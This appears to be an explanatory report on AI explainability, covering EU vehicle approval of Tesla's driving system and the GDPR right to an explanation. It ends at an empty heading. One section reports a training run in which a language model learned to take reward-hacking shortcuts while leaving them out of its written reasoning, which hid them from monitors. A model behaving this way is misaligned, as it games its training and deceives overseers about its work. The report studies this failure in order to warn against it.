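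*Beyond Explainability* (Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel, 2025) discusses evidence that explanations can make people less careful. Researchers have described a "white box paradox", in which explanations increase trust even though the recommendation is wrong, and a "halo effect", in which people stop checking the advice. A law requiring explanations could therefore reduce safety even if the opaque system stayed in use.

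In a fully automated car, explanations can hardly improve safety by helping people make better decisions. The passenger makes no driving decisions, and nobody could read an explanation and act on it in the second before a collision.

### Fool's gold

Babic and Cohen conclude that lawmakers who demand post hoc explanations are getting "fool's gold". They think people want explanations to plan what to do next, learn the real reasons for a decision and know whether someone deserves blame. A post hoc explanation often serves none of these purposes, because it only approximates the model that made the decision.

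They compare it to a clerk who has to tell a prisoner why a judge refused parole. The clerk looks through that morning's cases, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high school equivalency diploma in prison, and gives the lack of one as the reason. The judge may never have thought about diplomas. The prisoner could spend a year earning one for nothing, and lawyers challenging the judge would attack the wrong reason.

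The comparison is a little unfair to LIME, whose explanations are still approximations but have a better basis than the clerk's guess. The clerk only looked for a pattern in past decisions, whereas LIME can alter the prisoner's file, run the model again and check whether the result changes. This would often show that a diploma made no difference.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar whose view Babic and Cohen discuss, thinks decisions need legitimate reasons, which don't have to be the actual ones. A bank could justify refusing a loan by pointing to the applicant's low income, even if it doesn't know what drove its model's score. Whether that is enough for the applicant depends on what institutions owe people, but it clearly isn't enough for safety. Babic and Cohen imagine two pilots flying one behind the other. The leader slows down because of thick cloud but tells the follower that the gap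 between them had grown too large. Both are good reasons to slow down, but the next time they meet thick cloud, the leader will slow, the follower won't, and they may crash.

They also argue that the law can demand more of algorithms than of judges. People often don't know their own motives, so it would be pointless to require judges to state them. An interpretable model, by contrast, can supply the factors that produced its output. That is true, but only because someone chose an interpretable model over an opaque one, and that choice causes the extra errors.

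The most useful part of Babic and Cohen's argument is that they openly accept the loss of accuracy. If a post hoc method can satisfy a legal duty to explain, lawmakers can claim to have secured transparency without giving up any accuracy. If they want the real reasons for a decision, they should ask how many extra mistakes an interpretable model would make and decide whether the reasons are worth it. In the imaginary law school, the interpretable model makes three more mistakes among 150 applicants, and many people would accept that for a rule that applicants can read and plan around. In the driving example, using the interpretable model means six more deaths a year.

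They argue that the law should not require interpretable models in every case, because that would hold back innovation too much. They tentatively support banning opaque models in some cases, to protect democratic freedoms or fair procedure rather than safety.

### What engineers can do with an imperfect explanation

Most of this criticism concerns people who have to take an explanation on trust, but engineers can test one. If a heat map suggests that a model is relying on bone density, a doctor with a patient waiting can do little about it. An engineer can collect the same maps for hundreds of patients, check whether the pattern holds, and retrain the model without the shortcut. The explanation only has to be good enough to be worth testing, because a wrong one mostly wastes time.

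Engineers need such clues because ordinary testing can miss the same faults. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel want regulators to rely more on validation, in which independent bodies test whether a system's outputs are reliable, both before and after release. Validation suits opaque systems well, and it measures something much closer to safety. But shortcuts like the word "portable" on chest X-rays can inflate a medical model's test results, as *Mask of Truth* explains. If an engineer covers the lungs in a set of chest X-rays and the model still detects lung disease, the engineer learns that the model is using information from outside the lungs, which its test score didn't show.

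Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel would still require developers of validated systems to invest in explanations where the cost is reasonable and the benefit significant. The case for this seems strongest when the person reading the explanation can run further tests, as developers can and crash investigators sometimes can. It is weakest for a heat map on a busy doctor's screen, which is unfortunately the easiest kind of explanation for a law to require.

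### How pressure spoils an explanation

An explanation can become less useful if someone penalises what it reveals. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how this happened at Google. During training, a language model attempts many tasks, a grader scores its attempts, and the training process reinforces whatever led to high scores. Models sometimes learn to score well by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The model could then score better by leaving a shortcut out of its reasoning, even if it still took the shortcut.

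According to a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of the run, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. Anyone who monitored the model by looking for those terms would have seen a large apparent improvement. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them, which a reader of the reasoning would have missed, rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

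In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them in the other run, but it isn't evidence that the penalty caused the increase in shortcuts, which might have happened anyway as the model got better at earning scores.

The run was small, and Google did not use it for any production model, but Anthropic has made the same mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the written reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to this kind of pressure in about 8% of training episodes, and that this was at least the second such incident at the company.

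None of this shows that a legal duty to explain will make explanations less faithful. A statute would regulate companies, and a company could comply without training a model on its explanations. An interpretable model isn't exposed to the problem in the same way, because the rule a person reads is the one that produces the output. Even at the end of Google's run, almost two thirds of the model's shortcuts still appeared in its explanations.

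The danger arises if regulators punish companies for what their explanations contain. Suppose a bank pays a fine whenever an explanation shows that a customer's postcode affected a loan decision. The bank could stop using postcodes, but it might be cheaper to adjust the system until postcodes no longer appear in the explanations. With SHAP, choosing a different reference customer might be enough. With a language model, training could remove postcodes from the explanations without anyone intending it. A regulator can guard against this by changing the postcode, running the system again and fining the bank if the decision changes, whatever the explanation contains.

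## Do EU vehicle rules keep out driving systems that cannot be explained?

The main EU vehicle rules do not ban a driving system merely because its decisions can't be explained. The main obstacles for opaque systems are fixed limits on how a car may behave and tests designed for cars that behave the same way each time. Manufacturers must document their systems, but apparently they can do so without making a neural network understandable. In April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) Supervised, an end-to-end system, for use in the Netherlands.

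The rules are applied through type approval, which means an authority must certify that a type of vehicle or component meets the requirements before it is sold. RDW points out that in the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them once they are in use. An opaque system can therefore reach American drivers before any official has examined it, whereas in Europe its maker must first convince an authority that it meets the requirements.

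### No worse than a human driver

The main EU law on vehicles that drive without human supervision is *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, and cars that park themselves. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle is free of "unreasonable risk", which means a higher overall risk to its occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable situations. This test concerns safety outcomes, so a system can pass it even if nobody understands how it works.

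A footnote suggests a target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. The figure is only indicative, and a manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify it. Dividing the figure by average speed converts it to deaths per kilometre. At an average of 30 km/h, it is 3.3 deaths per billion kilometres, so the opaque car in the driving example, with 3.0, would pass and the explainable one, with 3.6, would fail. At 50 km/h, it is 2.0 and both cars would fail. If both cars beat the benchmark, the authority could approve both, because the regulation requires each to be compared with manual driving, not with the other.

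The manufacturer has to make this comparison for each safety-relevant scenario as well as overall, which could keep out a safer system. Suppose human drivers kill 4.0 people per billion kilometres, including 0.2 cyclists at roundabouts. A system that killed 3.0 people in total, including 0.3 cyclists at roundabouts, would save one life per billion kilometres and still fail. The rule is sensible in that it stops a manufacturer from making motorways safer at the expense of cyclists, but it can exclude a safer system for reasons unrelated to explanation.

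The regulation also sets fixed limits. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. If another vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is more than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.1 + 0.15 seconds

where v is the closing speed in metres per second. The formula assumes that the car brakes at 6 m/s², starts braking after 0.1 seconds and takes another 0.3 seconds to reach full force, which costs it about 0.15 seconds. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the threshold is 1.64 seconds. An authority can check this on a test track with measuring equipment, and the test is the same for opaque and explainable cars.

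A cap on registrations probably matters more to a company that wants to run a large fleet of driverless taxis. The special approval scheme for these vehicles allows no more than 1,500 registrations of each type per year. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* began to lift the cap, starting with automated parking at up to 30 km/h.

### What a manufacturer has to explain

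The 2022 regulation does require manufacturers to explain their automated driving systems (ADS). The manufacturer must list every input and describe "how each variable affects the ADS behaviour". It must also outline the software architecture, show how it arrived at the system's logic, and analyse the decision-making process for hazards. The car must record events such as emergency braking and, "as appropriate", the reason for each.

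In the duty to describe each variable, "variable" seems to mean an input such as a camera or a speed sensor, so a paragraph about each would be enough. The regulation supports this reading because it requires a simple explanation and brief documents. The Dutch approval of Tesla's system also supports it, because the UN rules for that system state the duty in almost the same words and Tesla did not ask for an exemption from it. If authorities instead counted each pixel value as a variable, no end-to-end system could comply, because its cameras produce millions of these values many times a second and nobody can describe how each one affects the steering.

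Officials must also check that the manufacturer's argument for the system's safety is "understandable and logical", but this requirement doesn't apply to the network itself. For example, a manufacturer might argue that a separate, simple program brakes whenever the network chooses a path through an obstacle. An official can follow that argument without knowing why the network chose the path.

One requirement is much harder to check from outside. If a risk to human life is unavoidable, the system may not give some people more weight than others because of their personal characteristics. An official could look for such a weighting in a hand-written planning program, but an end-to-end network might learn one from its training examples without anybody intending it. The authority could change the apparent age or sex of simulated pedestrians and see whether the car reacts differently, but it couldn't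 test every situation. An interpretable system would make the check easier, but the regulation does not require one.

### Fixed limits on driver assistance

Tesla's system comes under different rules because a human has to supervise it. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. Its drafters wanted it to be technologically neutral, but it contains many specific limits. In its original version:

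- When keeping its lane, a car may normally corner at no more than 3 m/s² of sideways acceleration, which is about 44 km/h on a bend with a 50-metre radius.
- The system must ask drivers to put their hands back on the wheel after five seconds, or after ten if it can confirm that they are watching the road.
- It may not begin a manoeuvre while it is warning an inattentive driver.
- It may not let the driver set a standing margin above the speed limit.

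A readable, hand-written program that took the bend at 50 km/h would break the cornering limit just as a neural network would. Faster cornering is allowed only under several conditions, including that the car tells the driver about the situation and keeps to the speed limit.

Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026), in *ADAS L2 developments*, a presentation for RDW, give two reasons why an end-to-end system may not meet every requirement. The first is that holding it to specific limits is sometimes impractical. A network that learns from human driving will learn to cross a line to get past a parked van, or to corner harder than usual to avoid an obstacle. Engineers can add a program that caps its steering at a fixed limit, but the result might be worse than either the network's own choice or a plan that took the limit into account.

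Their second reason is that traditional tests are hard to repeat with such a system, and here opacity does matter. Suppose a car stops for a dummy pedestrian at 40 km/h and at 60 km/h. If engineers can read the braking program, they can check that it does nothing unusual at 50 km/h, so the two tests cover the speeds in between. With an opaque network, the tests are weaker evidence about 50 km/h, and a change in the light or the colour of the dummy's coat might alter the result. The authority therefore needs more tests, or data from the road, which makes approval slower and more expensive but not impossible.

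Regulation 171 also has some requirements that officials can verify more easily by studying the design than by testing the car, and they have less to study in an end-to-end network. But if a system does not meet one of these requirements, the manufacturer may explain why and demonstrate that the system remains free of unreasonable risk.

UNECE has since loosened some of the limits. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) lists an adopted amendment that allows the system to start manoeuvres itself and to skip requests for the driver to hold the wheel. A further draft would extend both permissions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway had reservations about the draft because it might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

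### The new UN regulation and the AI Act

In June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted a regulation for fully automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the draft relied more on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case and monitoring in use than on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

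According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, a system must drive at least as well as a competent human. This may be a higher standard than the EU's 2022 regulation sets, because the average risk of manual driving includes drunk and exhausted drivers. It still applies to the car's driving rather than to how well anyone understands the system.

The new approach should suit end-to-end systems, since a manufacturer can use statistics and monitoring to argue that its system is safe instead of meeting a long list of limits. But it gives officials more discretion. An official might reasonably ask how the manufacturer knows that its network will behave as well in fog as it did in clear weather. If the engineers can't answer by explaining the network, they will need a lot of data from driving in fog. Some authorities might come to expect a convincing safety case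 to include explanations, even though the regulation emphasises performance.

The AI Act of 2024, the EU's general law on AI, does not directly require driving systems in cars to be explainable. It requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for the people who use them to interpret their output, but the Act as adopted exempts vehicles under EU type approval from most of its provisions, including this one. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes future vehicle rules about AI safety components, so those rules could later require transparency.

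### How Article 39 works

Tesla applied under Article 39 of Regulation 2018/858, the EU's general law on vehicle approval. This is an equivalence exemption, which lets a manufacturer depart from a technical rule if it proves at least equal safety. The steps, based on the presentation by Gouweleeuw and Mostert, RDW's own account and news reports of the Tesla case, are as follows:

1. The manufacturer applies to a national authority and states why its new technology is incompatible with particular rules.
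2. It describes the effects on safety and the environment, and the measures that will keep protection at least as high as under those rules.
3. It presents test results to prove this.
4. The authority checks the evidence on simulators, test tracks and public roads. If the application meets all the conditions, the authority must grant approval.
5. The approval is valid at first only in the authority's own country, though other member states may choose to recognise it.
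6. The authority applies to the Commission for EU-wide approval, and the member states vote. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 states, with at least 65% of the EU's population.
7. Regulators begin discussing whether to change the ordinary rules to allow the technology.

Article 39 requires the manufacturer to explain why its system is incompatible with existing rules, but not why the system makes individual decisions. The procedure is not reserved for opaque systems. RDW notes that Ford used it to get approval for hands-off motorway driving.

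The comparison in step 2 is the difficult part. Showing that a car is equally safe without requests to hold the wheel requires an estimate of how many crashes those requests prevent, and the rule does not include a crash rate. An authority therefore has to judge whether another measure, such as a camera that watches the driver's eyes, works as well.

### What Tesla asked for

Tesla's *Article 39*, an online collection of evidence for regulators, describes a network that imitates good human driving. The network chooses its path by "continuous probabilistic optimization", which Tesla considers incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". Tesla also argues that Regulation 171 prevents the network from taking safe, intuitive actions, and that the rules make the system less useful and comfortable, so fewer people would adopt something that makes roads safer.

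The argument about probability is weaker than it sounds, because Regulation 171 mostly limits what the car does, and a car that calculates with probabilities can still obey a speed limit. Tesla's five requests show the conflict more clearly. They concern a later version of the regulation, but the original shows what kind of rule was the obstacle.

| What Tesla wanted the car to do | Original rule | Tesla's main evidence |
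|---|---|---|
| Start manoeuvres itself on highways without asking for hands on the wheel, if it can watch the driver | Request after 5 seconds, or 10 if the driver is watching the road | 99% fewer minor collisions during lane changes than in manual driving |
| Do the same on other roads | Same | 95% fewer minor collisions during lane changes |
| Start manoeuvres regardless of the driver's detected state or any warning | No new manoeuvre during a warning | A warning in the previous 7 seconds in only 2.5% of lane changes |
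| Corner harder | Normally no more than 3 m/s² | 55–75% fewer events at or above 3 m/s² than in manual driving |
| Sometimes exceed the detected speed limit to match traffic | No standing margin above the limit | No faster than the median nearby vehicle in 98% of high-speed cases |

All five requests are about how the car behaves, and an interpretable system that drove the same way would need the same exemptions. The first two have the least to do with neural networks, because the car could display a prompt to hold the wheel whatever software was steering. Tesla's complaint about comfort and usefulness explains these requests better than its argument about probability does.

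Some of the evidence is also less reassuring in absolute numbers than in percentages. Of the 513 million lane changes Tesla counted, 2.5%, or nearly 13 million, began within seven seconds of a warning to the driver.

### The collision ratios

Tesla bases its general safety claim on crash rates in North America, where drivers used FSD for most of the nearly 2 billion miles it covered in 2025. For each type of road, it compares the collision rate with FSD to the rate for Teslas driven manually with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. In this comparison, the rate of major collisions with FSD was 69% lower on arterial roads, 50% lower on urban collector roads and 40% lower on local roads. The rate of minor collisions was 48% to 59% lower, depending on the type of road.

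If FSD caused these reductions, it would be a major advance in road safety. But Tesla acknowledges that it could not adjust for traffic density, weather, time of day or how complicated the driving was. Drivers choose when to switch FSD on, and they may use it more on easier journeys.

FSD could appear to prevent crashes simply because drivers use it more in easy conditions. Suppose there is one crash per million kilometres in easy conditions and four in difficult ones, whether or not FSD is on. If 90% of the kilometres with FSD are easy, but only half of the manual kilometres are, FSD will have 1.3 crashes per million kilometres and manual driving will have 2.5. The ratio is 0.52, close to some of Tesla's figures. Separating the results by type of road only partly corrects for this, because the same local road is much easier to drive on a quiet, dry afternoon than on a wet night.

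The ratios also measure the network and a supervising human together, so they can't establish how safely the network would drive alone. They don't compare FSD with an explainable assistance system either. Tesla argues that regulators should judge the whole arrangement, including the driver's ability to take over, and that is fair when they are deciding whether to approve the product.

### What RDW tested

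RDW did not rely on the American record, and warned that the US and European versions of FSD use different software and are not comparable. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, it compared data from European test vehicles using FSD with data from recent Teslas without it. The evidence included 1.8 million kilometres of European driving with FSD. RDW carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own and spent over 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy cities and extreme weather. Its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

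On 10 April 2026, after more than 18 months of testing, RDW approved the system for use in the Netherlands. Other member states could recognise the approval but did not have to (Electrek, *Tesla gets FSD Supervised approved in the Netherlands*, 2026). RDW also required Tesla to report on the system monthly instead of yearly.

When RDW announced the approval, it described FSD, with its strict monitoring of the driver, as "safer than other driver assistance systems". In an explanation published after a parliamentary debate in June, it made the weaker claim that the system was "at least as safe". That claim is easier to defend and closer to the standard in Article 39, which requires only equivalent safety.

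By the time of that explanation, nearly 40,000 Teslas with FSD had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". This is some evidence against common, serious faults, but the distance is too short to tell us much about the death rate. Even at 3.6 deaths per billion kilometres, the higher rate in the driving example, we would expect only about 0.09 deaths over that distance.

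### The smaller speed margin and the EU vote

ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* (2026) reports that Lithuania was the first country to recognise the Dutch approval, followed by Estonia. By early December, nearly a dozen countries besides the Netherlands, most of them small, had approved the system.

Larger countries were more reluctant. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026), a Reuters article, reports that France raised concerns about speed and driver monitoring and at first planned to oppose the system. Under pressure from France, Germany and others, Tesla tightened the monitoring and reduced the maximum margin above the posted speed limit from 50% to 10%. Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving.

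The smaller margin is further evidence that Tesla can put at least some limits on an end-to-end system. Limits on speed may be easier to impose than limits on steering, so this doesn't refute RDW's point about such systems in general. But a regulator shouldn't assume a rule is impossible to meet just because a manufacturer describes its network as probabilistic.

As of 5 December 2026, the member states had not voted on Tesla's system. They were expected to consider it at a meeting that the Commission had postponed to 15 December (The Star, *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech*, 2026). France announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour. A rejection would invalidate the national approvals, including the Dutch one. *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026) reports that the Commission confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes to get EU-wide approval.

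### The dispute over safety

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation in Brussels, wrote to RDW six days after the Dutch approval. In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), ETSC asks for public evidence that the system prevents more crashes than the emergency braking and lane-keeping technology that EU cars must already have. It cites American research that found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. It also asks how quickly drivers react with their hands off the wheel, whether the system detects a phone in the driver's hand, and whether RDW tested it at night.

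Some of its concerns come from the United States. The US road safety regulator was investigating whether FSD ignores red lights and whether it fails to warn drivers when glare or another problem impairs its cameras. US accident investigators had also concluded that drivers' overreliance on assisted driving contributed to two fatal crashes. The introduction to Regulation 171 notes that drivers may supervise a system less carefully the better it works.

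RDW's point that the American software is different would partly address the American investigations, since a fault in one version may not exist in the other. But the collision ratios also come from the American version, so Tesla can't easily use them as evidence of safety while dismissing the investigations as irrelevant.

In October 2026, Reuters published an investigation, which appeared as Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026). Seven traffic-safety researchers examined Tesla's methods for Reuters and found several problems with its European research:

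- The cars with FSD had covered too little distance for a meaningful comparison of crash rates with ordinary Teslas.
- Tesla therefore counted other events, such as hard braking, honking and low use of indicators. Hard braking may be a reasonable sign of danger, but the researchers thought honking and indicator use were poor ones.
- Professional drivers supervised the cars with FSD, while ordinary owners drove the others.

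All seven agreed that the study provided no evidence for Tesla's central claim in its European campaign, that FSD prevents fatal crashes. Nobody could tell from the study whether FSD saves lives, but that does not show that it is dangerous.

Reuters also obtained correspondence in which Tesla repeatedly tried to make RDW's examination less intensive and, with some success, to set the terms of the testing. Five experts on autonomous vehicle regulation were concerned about how conciliatory RDW's replies were. RDW responded that it assesses all manufacturers' systems "objectively and independently" and that contact with a manufacturer is a routine part of the process. It did not comment on the correspondence or on Tesla's European data.

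RDW's own tests are good evidence against the charge that it simply accepted Tesla's figures. But they don't show whether FSD reduces crashes, because 1,000 test runs are too few to measure the rate of rare collisions, although they can reveal bad behaviour.

The Tesla case is therefore a poor example of the law rejecting a safer system because it cannot be explained. The first authority to examine the system approved it, a human has to supervise it, and its safety advantage is in dispute. If Tesla is right about that advantage, people may have died because of the 18 months of testing, but RDW spent that time looking for evidence that the system was safe, not for an explanation of the network.

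### Opaque network, secret file

ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* objects that a committee could approve the system for the whole EU in private. RDW says it can't always publish details because manufacturers give it commercially sensitive information. Regulation 171 lets a manufacturer keep some of its safety analysis on its own premises, as long as officials can inspect it there.

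This secrecy is a separate problem from the network's opacity. If RDW published the whole file, outside researchers could check the statistics even though the network stayed opaque. The public still wouldn't know how often cars crashed while using an interpretable system if Tesla switched to one but kept the file secret.

None of ETSC's nine questions is about why the network makes a particular driving decision. RDW could answer them with test results, crash data and a description of how the car monitors its driver. Publishing those answers might expose some of Tesla's trade secrets, but it would not require taking a safer car off the market. The Commission could also make EU-wide approval conditional on Tesla recording the weather, light and traffic whenever drivers use the system. That would help researchers find out how much of the difference in collision rates comes from FSD and how much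 from drivers choosing easier journeys.

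## Does the GDPR's right to an explanation rule out opaque systems?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does not ban opaque systems in general. It gives people a right to an explanation of important decisions that a computer makes about them without real human involvement. The explanation must describe what the system actually did, but a company can often provide one without making the system readable, by working out which changes to the person's data would have changed the result. French rules on government decisions and US credit rules come closer to a ban.

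### What each provision covers

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Automatic refusal of an online loan application would count. A company may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and includes safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. The limits are stricter for sensitive data such as health records.

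The other provisions determine what the company has to tell people about these decisions, and when.

| Provision | When it applies | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | When a company collects data from the person | Notice of automated decisions, "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences |
| Article 14 | When a company gets the data from somebody else, normally within a month | The same |
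| Article 15 | Whenever the person asks, including after a decision | The same, plus a copy of the data |
| Article 22 | When a company automates a decision under a contract or with consent | A human to intervene, and a chance to give their view and contest the decision |
| Recital 71 | When courts interpret the articles | "An explanation of the decision reached" |

Only the recital mentions an explanation of a particular decision, and recitals can't create rights by themselves. Scholars argued for years about whether the right existed.

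### The argument over the right

In 2016, the Oxford researchers Goodman and Flaxman argued that the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation. They thought an adequate explanation would at least have to show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, which is hard to do for a large neural network. If they were right, the law would put heavy pressure on companies to use simpler models.

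Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017 that the right did not exist. They pointed out that the legislators had mentioned an explanation in a recital but left it out of Article 22. Articles 13 and 14 normally apply before the company has decided anything, so the company can only describe how its system works in general. Article 15 uses the same words, and they thought it should be read the same way. On their reading, a bank would have to tell customers that it scores them by income and payment history, but not why it refused a particular customer.

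The weak point is Article 15, because a person can use it after the decision, when there is a result to explain. Selbst and Powles, two legal scholars, argued that information is only meaningful if it helps people use their other rights, including the right to contest a decision. A customer can't do much to contest a bank's refusal with only a general description of its software. The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) later reasoned similarly.

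### Who has to explain a credit score

The first case to reach the court concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency told her the score and described its method in broad terms but refused, citing trade secrecy, to reveal which factors it had used or how it weighted them. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

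The CJEU (2023) ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. In this case, banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The court worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe the customer no explanation, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

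The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody complains. This makes it harder to avoid the rules by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. But Article 22 probably still doesn't cover decisions made by a loan officer who weighs the score against other evidence, so a company can keep an opaque model if it employs such an officer.

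### What a company has to say

The second judgment, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), was about a €10-a-month phone contract. A mobile operator turned a customer down because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached this result, the company said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her showed a very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment.

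The court recognised "a genuine right to an explanation", which it based on Article 15 with support from recital 71. Its main reason was that people can't effectively contest a decision without understanding the grounds for it. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data to get the result. If the customer's real assessment differed from the one described to her, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain the difference.

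An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the company to disclose much more, including its mathematical formula, the customer's value for each factor and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The CJEU instead held that a company does not comply by just sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because most people wouldn't understand either. A company with an interpretable model therefore has to do more than publish it, and a company can't refuse to give an explanation on the ground that its model is too complicated.

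The judgment suggests that a practical way to comply is to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is essentially a counterfactual explanation. National courts may accept this as sufficiently transparent in cases about profiling. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) credits Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell with devising counterfactual explanations to give people useful advice without exposing a model's workings. Wachter and Mittelstadt, who had denied that the right existed, therefore helped to develop a way for opaque systems to satisfy it.

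The words "actually applied" do make some post hoc explanations risky. Fresz and colleagues found that current explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, don't fully meet the requirements of European law, especially on correctness. A counterfactual is safer because the bank can check it by rerunning the model, but the bank can still choose which counterfactual to give. If either a higher income or a different postcode would have got the customer a loan, the bank may prefer to mention only the income. But it must also let people understand which of their data it used, so it couldn't properly leave out the postcode altogether.

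### Trade secrets

A company can't refuse to explain a decision just because the explanation contains a trade secret. It must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the judgment. The same procedure applies if an explanation would reveal other people's personal data. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU ruled that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion.

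Letting a judge inspect the system works well when it is secret but simple. The judge could read the weights in a scoring formula and check that they match what the company told the customer. The judge would learn little from reading the weights of a large neural network, but could order the company to test its explanation by running the network on altered applications.

### Article 86 and the omnibus

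Article 86 of the AI Act gives a separate right to an explanation. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, describes it as a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The organisation that uses the system must provide the explanation, but the developer must give that organisation the information it needs to do so.

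Article 86 of the EU AI Act can apply when a person makes the final decision with the help of AI, so it partly fills the gap left by the GDPR's focus on solely automated decisions. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation. It also requires less explanation of the system than Goodman and Flaxman had in mind, since an employer could explain a hiring model's role and the main reasons for rejecting a candidate without explaining every step inside the model.

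It is unclear whether people can use the right in Article 86 of the AI Act yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) reports that this postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, but SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026. One could argue that Article 86 already applies, because it gives a right to the people affected and doesn't regulate how companies build high-risk systems. A company could reply that the right means little until the rules on high-risk systems take effect.

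The omnibus changes to the GDPR are still proposals. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the European Commission's text would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The text would also confirm that a company may automate a decision for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would make automated decisions easier to justify but wouldn't by itself remove the duty to explain them.

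The member states seem less keen on changing Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council, which represents their governments, appeared to drop the Commission's changes to the article. The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (Council of the EU, 2026). According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Parliament should have its own position in February 2027, and only then can the two begin to negotiate a final text.

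A less conspicuous proposal could matter more. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission's text would let companies refuse abusive requests for access to personal data, or charge for them. The right to an explanation is part of this right of access. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) gives the example of Uber drivers who used access requests to defend their rights as workers. A company in a similar dispute might argue that such requests were abusive because the workers were really gathering evidence against it.

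### The French decision

France's Constitutional Council went further in decision 2018-765 DC, on the law that adapted French data protection to the GDPR. It let public bodies base decisions about individuals on an algorithm alone, but they may not use algorithms that revise themselves without supervision, and they must explain each decision clearly and in detail. To do so, they must control the algorithm and any changes to it.

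The Council's condition about self-revising algorithms only restricts systems that keep learning after approval without human checks, whether the model is readable or opaque. Suppose a town uses a neural network to allocate nursery places. If the town tests the network, approves it and then leaves it unchanged, the network isn't revising its own rules, even though it learned them from data. If the network retrains itself every night on new applications and nobody checks the result, the town can't let it decide alone.

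The duty to explain is the greater obstacle for opaque systems. French administrative law lets people ask which parameters a public algorithm used and, where relevant, how they were weighted in their own case. A points system has such weights, but in a neural network the effect of one input depends on the others, so there may be no single weight to report. This fits Beaudouin and colleagues' doubts about convolutional networks. Even so, both conditions apply only when the algorithm is the sole basis for a decision, so an official can still decide a case using the same network as one piece of evidence among several.

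### American credit notices

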